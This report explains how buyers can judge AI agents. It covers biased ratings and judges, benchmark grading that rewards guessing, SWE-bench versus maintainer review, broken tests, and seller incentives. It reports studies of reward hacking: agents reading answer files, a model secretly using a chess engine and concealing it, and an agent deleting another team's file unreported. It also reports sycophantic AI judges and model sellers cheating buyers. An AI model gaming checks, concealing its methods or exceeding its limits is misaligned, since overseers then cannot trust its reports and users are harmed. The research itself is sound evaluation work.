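Another weakness of such ratings is their timing. Someone who clicks thumbs-up just after reading advice doesn't yet know whether it will work. In a passage quoted on its user forum, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating an answer's consequences before asking for a rating. This could help if the simulation is realistic, though rating an answer by its simulated outcome still involves the difficulties of judging decisions by results.

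### Why guessing pays

A score can favour plausible answers even when the judge never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks have an answer key, so a wrong answer earns no points, however fluent it is. But "I don't know" usually earns no points either, so a system that is unsure can score higher on average by giving a plausible guess.

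In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading that gives no credit for admitting ignorance encourages models to state plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns zero. A model with any chance of being right then scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance, even if it is guessing a stranger's birthday with a one-in-365 chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

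Grading helps explain why hallucinations persist, but they start in the first stage of training. The model learns from text in which many facts appear only once and can't be inferred from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but that would lower its score on most benchmarks.

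Their solution is to announce a confidence threshold, t, with each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score if:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80%, it averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

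This can change which model looks better. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show their scores per 100 questions, calculated with and without the penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Didn't answer | Score without penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
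|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than the other model, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to o4-mini because neither model answered under a rule that penalised errors. Still, a buyer who saw only the accuracy scores would choose o4-mini, even though it guesses.

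The same rule applies to an agent that can pass difficult cases to staff. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the kitchen shop £20, and an employee's review costs £5 and is always right. The agent should decide alone only if (1 − p) × £20 is less than £5, so p must be above 0.75. Compared with a review, a correct decision saves £5 and a wrong one loses £15, so the penalty is again three times the reward.

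The proposal has several weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error would do in a particular use. A benchmark can't account for the harm in every use, so its thresholds are partly arbitrary. The proposal also treats all errors alike, although a wrong birthday in a biography matters less than a wrong dose in a prescription. And for some purposes it rewards abstention too much, since a model that answered "I don't know" to every SimpleQA question would score zero and beat both models in the table. A buyer learns more from the shares of right, wrong and missing answers than from any single score.

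The rule also assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will keep answering and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Telling it the penalty doesn't give it this ability, but comparing its errors at different thresholds would show whether the model has it.

For buyers, the biggest difficulty is that a penalty works only if the judge recognises the error. Suppose a judge approves half of all wrong answers, roughly as Wen's programmers did after RLHF. With t = 0.75, half of the wrong answers would earn one point and the other half would lose three, an average loss of one point. Answering would then raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, not 75%. If the judge approved three-quarters of the wrong answers, they would score zero on average, and any guess with a chance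 of being right would again raise the expected score. Kalai and colleagues raise a related problem, that several existing benchmarks use language models to grade answers, and these graders may occasionally accept a confident bluff.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature*. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, again traces the problem to both early training and accuracy-based tests. Adding the rule to a benchmark takes one sentence in the instructions, but it is harder to persuade developers to compete on benchmarks that make their models' scores look lower.

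### Do raters mean what they choose?

All of these methods assume that a rater's choice reflects a considered opinion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people online to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

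The swap was hard to spot because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side. The result doesn't prove that the original choices were bad, but it does mean that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater had good reasons. The same participants agreed with the existing labels in the data only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

Careless or inconsistent raters can change a verdict as well as add noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. These were judgements about values, and the researchers think ratings are more trustworthy when one answer is clearly better than the other.

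Wu also tested how bad ratings affect a reward model by swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers in its training data. With 10% of the labels swapped, a smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. Swapping half of the labels at random left them with no information. Wu then used a reward model trained on those labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Another reward model, trained on the original labels, scored the picks no higher than random choices. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

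### What sways an AI judge

A reward model that has learned little about quality can still reward length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Singhal and colleagues trained a language model on users' votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and the model learned to write longer answers of lower quality. People have similar weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were long or assertive.

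Developers also ask general-purpose language models to judge which of two answers is better. Wu tested 15 such models on 200 pairs of answers. After each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, the experimenter calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, but the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

Open pressure changed the models' choices much more often than a calm false statement did. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but pushed it to choose differently, the median model of 13 switched in 91.4% of cases. A developer or seller who hints at the preferred verdict may therefore get it from the judge regardless of the answers' quality. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may overstate how easily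 the best current judges can be swayed.

DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only its choice, without reasons. Six models detected almost all of the false statements whether or not they had given reasons. Models were also easier to sway when their first preference had been weak, which is a problem because a buyer most needs an independent opinion in close cases.

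Careful design can make an AI judge more reliable. The clearest evidence comes from the reading experiment, where Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the passage it was supposed to judge answers against. Papadatos and Freedman, cited by Shapira and colleagues, reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an improvement from having AI systems argue against each other when the feedback comes from AI systems rather than people.

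Wu found that a developer can detect swapped labels, even when only 10% are swapped, by training several reward models and comparing their scores with those of models trained on clean data, but few developers have labels they know are clean. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of AI-graded answers, contained a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by reading the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

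## What does passing a test show about an agent's decisions in use?

Software tests avoid many of the biases of human raters and AI judges because a computer runs the program and compares its behavior with the expected behavior. Experienced developers can also review the same code by hand, so software is one of the few fields where researchers can measure how far a good test score overstates the quality of an agent's work. In most other jobs that buyers give to agents, the tests are worse and nobody has measured how far they overstate quality.

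SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent gets the problem report and the old code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards if the change hasn't broken anything they cover. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. In 2024, engineers working with OpenAI filtered out unsuitable problems, and the remaining 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

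### Would the developers accept the work?

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each change.

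The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. All the human changes had been good enough for the real projects, so METR treated the rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions. Many of the rejected changes were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

METR divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68 to allow for this strictness. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems, and the maintainers accept 34 of its changes. The adjusted acceptance rate is 34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%, so the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate shrinks from 26 percentage points to 10. In the actual study, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The average test pass rate was therefore about 58%, and the adjusted acceptance rate was about 33%.

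The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a sound AI change as a sound human one. They may not be, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and the maintainers may have remembered some of the human changes. Outside such experiments, maintainers can apply an even looser standard. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers who dismiss contributions as low-quality AI work usually give no reason, and that the reasons they do give range from concrete failures to "looks AI to me".

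The maintainers in the METR study gave a main reason for most rejections. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't properly fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. A buyer can often tolerate clumsy code for a while, but not a fix that doesn't work. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

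The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. A company that subtracted the average gap from a seller's test score could therefore get a very inaccurate estimate of how the agent would perform on its own code.

METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers also couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, which made the review artificial. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient in that respect. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is well behind the models on sale in December 2026.

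Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models. The nearest equivalent is Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). More than 20 open-source developers set tasks from their own projects and wrote the criteria for an acceptable solution, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

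These scores don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the tasks are different and deliberately hard. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. But the criteria show what ordinary tests tend to leave out. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in another part of the code, a thorough agent should fix it in both places. Similarly, if the kitchen shop asks an agent to correct one unjust refusal, it would want the agent to find the outdated 30-day setting as well.

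Other recent evidence suggests that agents' work is improving but still needs more correction than people's. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, the maintainer de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the changes people send him. His impression is that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes after popular projects had accepted them. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for these changes as for human changes in the same projects and period. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of problem, which could account for some of the difference.

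### Tests that are too strict or too lax

A low score can also mislead, because some tests reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers only one of three issues that the original developer fixed together, but the tests check all three.

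Some models passed faulty tests anyway because the answers were in their training data. The benchmark's problems come from public code, which AI developers use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

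OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the leading models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Experienced engineers, five per task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

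Faults in tests and instructions bias scores in both directions. An agent looks worse than it is when tests are so strict that they reject correct work, or when instructions omit something the tests require. It looks better than it is when tests check too little and accept incomplete work. Suppose an agent does 70 of 100 tasks correctly and is equally good at every kind of task. If 20 tasks have tests that reject all correct solutions, it loses 14 points, and if another ten have tests that accept anything, it gains three, for a score of 59. With a different mix, the two errors could cancel out, and the total would be right although many individual verdicts were wrong.

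Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 of the best model's 80.3 points, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, benefited from lax tests or memorised some answers, although OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

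Reviewers probably find tests that are too strict more easily than tests that are too lax, because a strong model's failure gives them a reason to check the test, while a wrongly accepted solution looks like a success. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers chose tests that check too little as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while the review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

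### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also exploit a weak test, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A coding agent might write a program that works only for the examples in the tests, or alter the program that calculates its score. It might also find the solution somewhere it wasn't supposed to look, which NIST calls "solution contamination". If the kitchen shop judged its refund agent by the number of closed tickets, the agent could score well by closing tickets without answering them.

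Cheating can account for a large part of a test score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the test system's answer files. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, often by different methods.

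It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to play chess. In all 20 runs, the model secretly used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose its moves. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it didn't use the program in any of five further runs. This small test suggests that some cheating comes from instructions with more than one reasonable reading. The concealment is harder to excuse, because a buyer who saw only the results would have thought the model was good at chess.

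The most current comparison between models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

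| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the 95% range for Opus 5.5 runs from about 1% to 8%, but the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance. A developer's name is a poor guide to a model's score, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

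A cheating rate doesn't count honest mistakes, such as when an agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly refuses a return. The rate in use may also differ from the rate in these scenarios, especially if several agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six leading models in which agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would count. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, so a buyer who catches one agent cheating may also need to remove its work from the records that the others read.

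### Diagnosing simulated patients

In medicine, researchers can test an AI system on old cases that doctors eventually diagnosed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft paper, does this with written simulations built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests. Another AI model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. The score depends on whether the final diagnosis is right, and the researchers also count the cost of visits and tests.

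This is closer to a real decision than an exam question that gives all the facts at once. Someone who never orders the decisive test will probably miss the diagnosis, and someone who orders every test will run up a large bill. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to imitate a panel of physicians who suggest diagnoses and choose the next test.

With OpenAI's o3 as the language model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for generalist physicians. Its diagnoses cost 20% less than the physicians' and 70% less than o3's without the system. A version set up for maximum accuracy diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly.

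The results show that the system can choose questions and tests well enough to reach a known diagnosis, and that it did so more often than these physicians under the same rules. They don't show how well physicians do in a hospital, where they can examine the patient and ask a specialist. The physicians' 20% also reflects how hard the cases were, so it is a poor estimate of their accuracy with ordinary patients.

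Simulations also leave out much of what makes patients difficult. A gatekeeper answers the question it gets, but a real patient may misunderstand the question, forget a symptom or not come back for a test. The doctors in the original cases didn't order every possible test, so the simulation's builders must decide what to do when the AI system requests a result that doesn't exist. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a better outcome, since some diseases have no good treatment.

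The choice of cases also matters, because a system that suspects rare diseases too often can still score well on a test made up of difficult cases. Suppose an AI system recognises a rare disease in eight of every ten patients who have it, but also suspects it in 5% of patients who don't. It would score 80% on a test using only patients with the disease. In a clinic where ten of 1,000 patients have the disease, it would find eight of them and raise about 50 false alarms. All 304 of Microsoft's cases were difficult, so the results can't show how many false alarms MAI-DxO would raise in an ordinary clinic.

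A separate study in *Science* included real cases from an emergency department. epocrates' summary of the study, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), reports that OpenAI's o1 model consistently outperformed physicians across a range of diagnostic tasks. It still recommends using such models only as an aid until researchers have validated them prospectively, by following new patients whose diagnosis is not yet known.

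### A trial on the buyer's own cases

A benchmark score is most useful for narrowing down a list of agents. If one agent scores far higher than another on sound tests of work like the buyer's, without cheating, it is probably the better candidate. But an average score depends on the benchmark's mix of cases, which may differ from the buyer's.

Suppose a benchmark for refund agents contains 80% simple claims, which depend only on dates and receipts, and 20% disputes about damage. The kitchen shop's website already settles most simple claims automatically, so only 40% of the claims that reach the agent are simple and the other 60% are disputes:

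| Agent | Simple claims decided correctly | Disputes decided correctly | Benchmark score | Score on the shop's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Agent A scores higher on the benchmark, but agent B would make fewer mistakes at this shop. A's error rate there would be twice its error rate on the benchmark, even though the benchmark measured A accurately. If the seller published separate scores for simple claims and disputes, the manager could do this calculation before buying.

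A trial on the shop's own past claims reflects the mix of claims the shop receives. It also tests the agent with the shop's actual terms, order records and customers' messages, including any faulty lookups. The shop should pick the claims at random to preserve that mix, because staff choosing from memory will tend to pick unusual ones. It can add a group of rare but expensive claims and report those results separately.

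The shop then needs correct answers to compare with the agent's decisions. Its old decisions are a poor standard because some of them were wrong. A better standard is to have two experienced employees decide each claim independently, using the full file, before they see what the agent did. If they still disagree after discussing a claim, the problem may be a gap in the shop's policy rather than a mistake by the agent.

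When tested on past claims, the agent must see only what was known when the customer wrote. An old order record may now contain the words "refund paid", and an agent that reads them can copy the earlier decision without judging the claim. The shop should restore the records as they stood on that day and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. It should also read some of the agent's logs, especially for claims the agent unexpectedly got right.

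For decisions without a clear right answer, the shop can use METR's idea of a human baseline. It mixes the agent's decisions with old staff decisions on similar claims, removes the names, and asks a manager to approve or reject each one. If she approves 75% of the agent's decisions and 85% of the staff's, the agent is ten percentage points behind the people it would replace, a smaller gap than its 25% rejection rate alone may suggest.

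Testing on past claims has the same limits as any replay, and none of those claims come from customers who have learned what to write to get a refund from this agent. The result applies only to the version the shop tested, so the shop should withhold some of the cases and answers from the seller and use them to test the agent again when the seller changes the underlying model.

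## What do sellers gain when buyers cannot check?

A seller who expects a buyer to retest an agent has a reason to maintain the agent's quality. Many buyers never retest, and some couldn't judge the results if they did. Sellers can spend less on each decision their agents make for these buyers without losing sales.

### When good agents leave the market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, some of which are lemons.

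Suppose half of the refund agents on sale are good and half are poor. A good agent is worth £100 a month to a shop and costs its seller £80 to provide. A poor one is worth £40 and costs £20. A shop that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £70. At that price the sellers of good agents lose £10 a month, so they withdraw. Shops then realise that only poor agents remain and pay no more than £40. Nobody sells a good agent any more, although each would have produced a gain of £20 a month for the shop and the seller to share.

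This collapse need not happen if at least two-thirds of the agents are good, because the average value would then be £80 or more and good agents could stay on the market. With 80% good agents, shops would pay up to £88. The seller of a good agent would then earn £8 a month and the seller of a poor one £68, so sellers of poor agents profit most when most of their competitors sell good ones.

In Akerlof's model, a car's quality is fixed as either good or bad, but the seller of an AI agent can vary the quality of the agent's work from case to case.

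### Doing too little, doing too much, or billing for nothing

In the model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer published in 2006, the seller finds out what the buyer needs, then chooses what to do and what to charge. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter distinguish three ways to cheat. Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment is doing more than it needs, and overcharging is billing for work that the seller didn't do. An AI agent offers opportunities for all of them:

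| Kind of cheating | At a garage | With an AI agent | Pricing that encourages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Leaves the fault in place | Uses a model too weak for the case, or skips a search | A fixed fee per month or per case |
| Overtreatment | Replaces parts that still work | Runs an expensive model and ten searches to check one date | A fee that rises with use |
| Overcharging | Bills for a filter it never changed | Bills for a larger model, or more text, than it used | Any fee based on records that only the seller sees |

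*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a seller could advertise the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and secretly answer with the 70-billion-parameter version. The buyer would pay for the larger model and see only the text of the replies. The seller would overcharge the buyer even if the smaller model handled a claim correctly, and would also undertreat the buyer if the claim needed the larger model.

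Many sellers charge by the token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one. The same reply can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model produced "refund" as one token and the seller reported "ref" and "und", the buyer would pay twice as much for the word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that sellers could profit from such false reports even if they published the probabilities from which the model chose each token. Publishing them makes it hard to compute the longest split that a buyer would believe, but a faster, approximate method still finds profitable ones. The paper proves that a price removes the incentive to misreport tokens only if it is proportional to the number of characters. A price per character would still reward an agent for writing more than the case needs.

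Sellers could profit from these tricks, but that doesn't mean many use them. Poor work can also come from a lack of skill. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, cite field experiments that put undertreatment in car repair at around 75%, and point out that experts' limited ability to diagnose problems can harm customers, just as fraud can.

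### A market in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 students, who played buyers or sellers for 16 rounds in groups of eight. A buyer's problem was minor or serious with equal probability, and only the seller found out which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. Buyers received 10 points if the repair worked, and paid the seller's price either way. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

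With no rules, a selfish seller always does the cheap repair and charges the higher price. That repair works half the time, so the buyer expects 5 points (0.5 × 10) minus the price. Prices are whole numbers, so the buyer gets more than the 1.6 points from not trading only if the price is 3 or less. But a seller who charges 3 earns 1 point, which is less than 1.6, so in theory nobody trades.

The researchers tried two rules. Under liability, the seller had to fix the problem. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which repair the seller made, and the seller could charge only for that repair. In theory, either rule is enough to get the seller to choose the right repair. For instance, a seller who charges 6 for the cheap repair and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 points from each, so has no reason to choose the wrong one.

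The table shows what happened when buyers met sellers at random and couldn't recognise them. The last column gives the gains from trade as a share of the maximum.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Serious problems undertreated | Minor repairs overcharged | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
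| Both | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |

Verifiability had almost no benefit. Only about 4% of the price pairs gave sellers the same profit from both repairs. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which earned sellers 4 points for the cheap repair and 2 for the expensive one. Buyers could see what the seller had done, but they still couldn't know in advance what they would need.

Without liability, buyers earned about 1 point per round and would have earned more by staying out of the market. Yet 27% of the sellers who faced no rules did the right repair in every round, so sellers behaved better than the theory predicted.

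Competition mostly changed prices. When buyers could choose among four sellers and no rule applied, the average price paid fell from 7.1 to 5.4 points, and 73% of buyers traded. But sellers undertreated 73% of serious problems, and the gains were only 13% of the maximum. Neither the undertreatment rate nor the gains differed significantly from the results without competition.

These buyers learned after every round whether their problem was fixed, so they could punish poor work more easily than the kitchen shop can.

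### Language models as sellers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used almost the same game, played once, with four competing sellers. In some markets, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role. The simulated buyers in these markets all approached a seller when liability applied, and none did when it didn't. A model told to maximise its own income cheated whenever the rules allowed it, and a model with no stated goal also cheated heavily. A model told to care about fairness or about the total income of both sides was mostly honest when no rules applied.

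Erlei then recruited people. With no rules, 66% of human buyers approached a human seller, but only 44–50% approached a Claude seller that was maximising its own income. With liability, the difference disappeared, and 77–78% approached the seller in either case.

The sellers still gained from using the model. With no rules, groups of four human sellers earned 3.2 points in total, and groups of four Claude sellers that knew only the instructions earned 5.2. The four buyers' total fell from 7.4 to 3.6 points, less than the 6.4 they would have earned by staying out. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, which required Claude to serve the seller's interest, while the human sellers could be as honest as they liked. About 30% of the human sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer.

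One version of Claude also had records of 300 choices by human buyers and the prices they were offered. Under verifiability, it set prices that made both repairs equally profitable, which human buyers could take as a sign of honesty. They approached it as often as they approached human sellers, but it did the cheap repair every time.

In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude, and most did. More delegated when they could choose Claude's goal, and the most popular choices were the seller's own income and the total income of both sides. With no rules, 80% of buyers entered the market if they could see the chosen goal and 66% if they couldn't. Showing the goals cut the share of buyers who picked a purely self-interested model from 53% to 11%.

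Sellers earned the most, 1.9 points each, when every model served only its seller and buyers didn't know it. Buyers then averaged 1.2 points, less than they would have earned by staying out. When sellers chose their model's goal and buyers saw it, sellers earned 1.5 points and buyers 2.9. Disclosure therefore helped buyers, but the experimenter guaranteed that it was true. Outside the experiment, a shop would have to take the seller's word for what is in the agent's hidden instructions.

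In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Prices fell quickly, and from the fourth round almost all the simulated buyers entered the market, even though self-interested sellers planned to undertreat nearly every serious problem. Buyers looked at prices but ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. Each active seller served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 in the 2011 experiment, so sellers with low prices took most of the market.

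Simulated buyers cannot show how many real buyers would enter such a market. Claude's simulated buyers never approached a seller without liability, but nearly half of the people in a similar position did. Real firms can also ask other customers, negotiate terms and cancel, and someone at the firm is accountable for the loss. The simulated sellers show only how much a model's honesty can depend on a line in its instructions. They don't show that a refund agent would cheat its buyer, since nobody normally instructs it to. Both models are well behind those on sale in December 2026.

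### What counts as a resolved case

Many sellers of customer-service agents now charge per resolved case, and Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* argues that this aligns the seller's income with the buyer's results. Charging this way removes the reason to overtreat, because the seller pays for any unnecessary searches. But the seller also keeps whatever it saves by doing too little, as long as the case still counts as resolved.

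Fin, the customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per "outcome", on top of a small base plan. The main kind of outcome is a resolution, which is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "that helped" and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Intercom counts the case as resolved and bills for it. This includes customers who leave because the answer frustrated them, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes them to staff. Intercom would therefore earn $0.99 if the customer with the kettle accepted a wrong refusal on day 45 and left.

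Fin charges nothing if the customer asks for a person or doesn't answer a clarifying question. If she returns to the same conversation later, it deducts the charge. The terms list no such deduction if she phones the shop instead.

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a 2025 post on Intercom's forum, a buyer complained that conversations stayed labeled "resolved by Fin" even after staff had replied after Fin. Fin's terms allow this if the customer hadn't asked for more help. Another user suspected that the rule stops buyers from avoiding the fee by having their own staff step in, so buyers may also have a reason to cheat.

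SparrowDesk, a smaller seller, also bills for customers who stay silent for 24 hours. Zendesk is stricter. It waits 72 hours and then uses a language model to evaluate from the conversation whether the agent resolved the request satisfactorily. Zendesk bills only for the cases that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", and labels the rest "contained resolutions".

The check catches many bad answers, such as a reply to a different question, that would count as resolved under the silence rule alone. But the model judges only the text of the conversation, which wouldn't show that a polite refusal relied on an outdated returns period. Info-Tech's *Zendesk bets on AI that solves not just deflects* argues that buyers need something like Zendesk's separate quality score, which covers every conversation, to check claims of verified resolutions.

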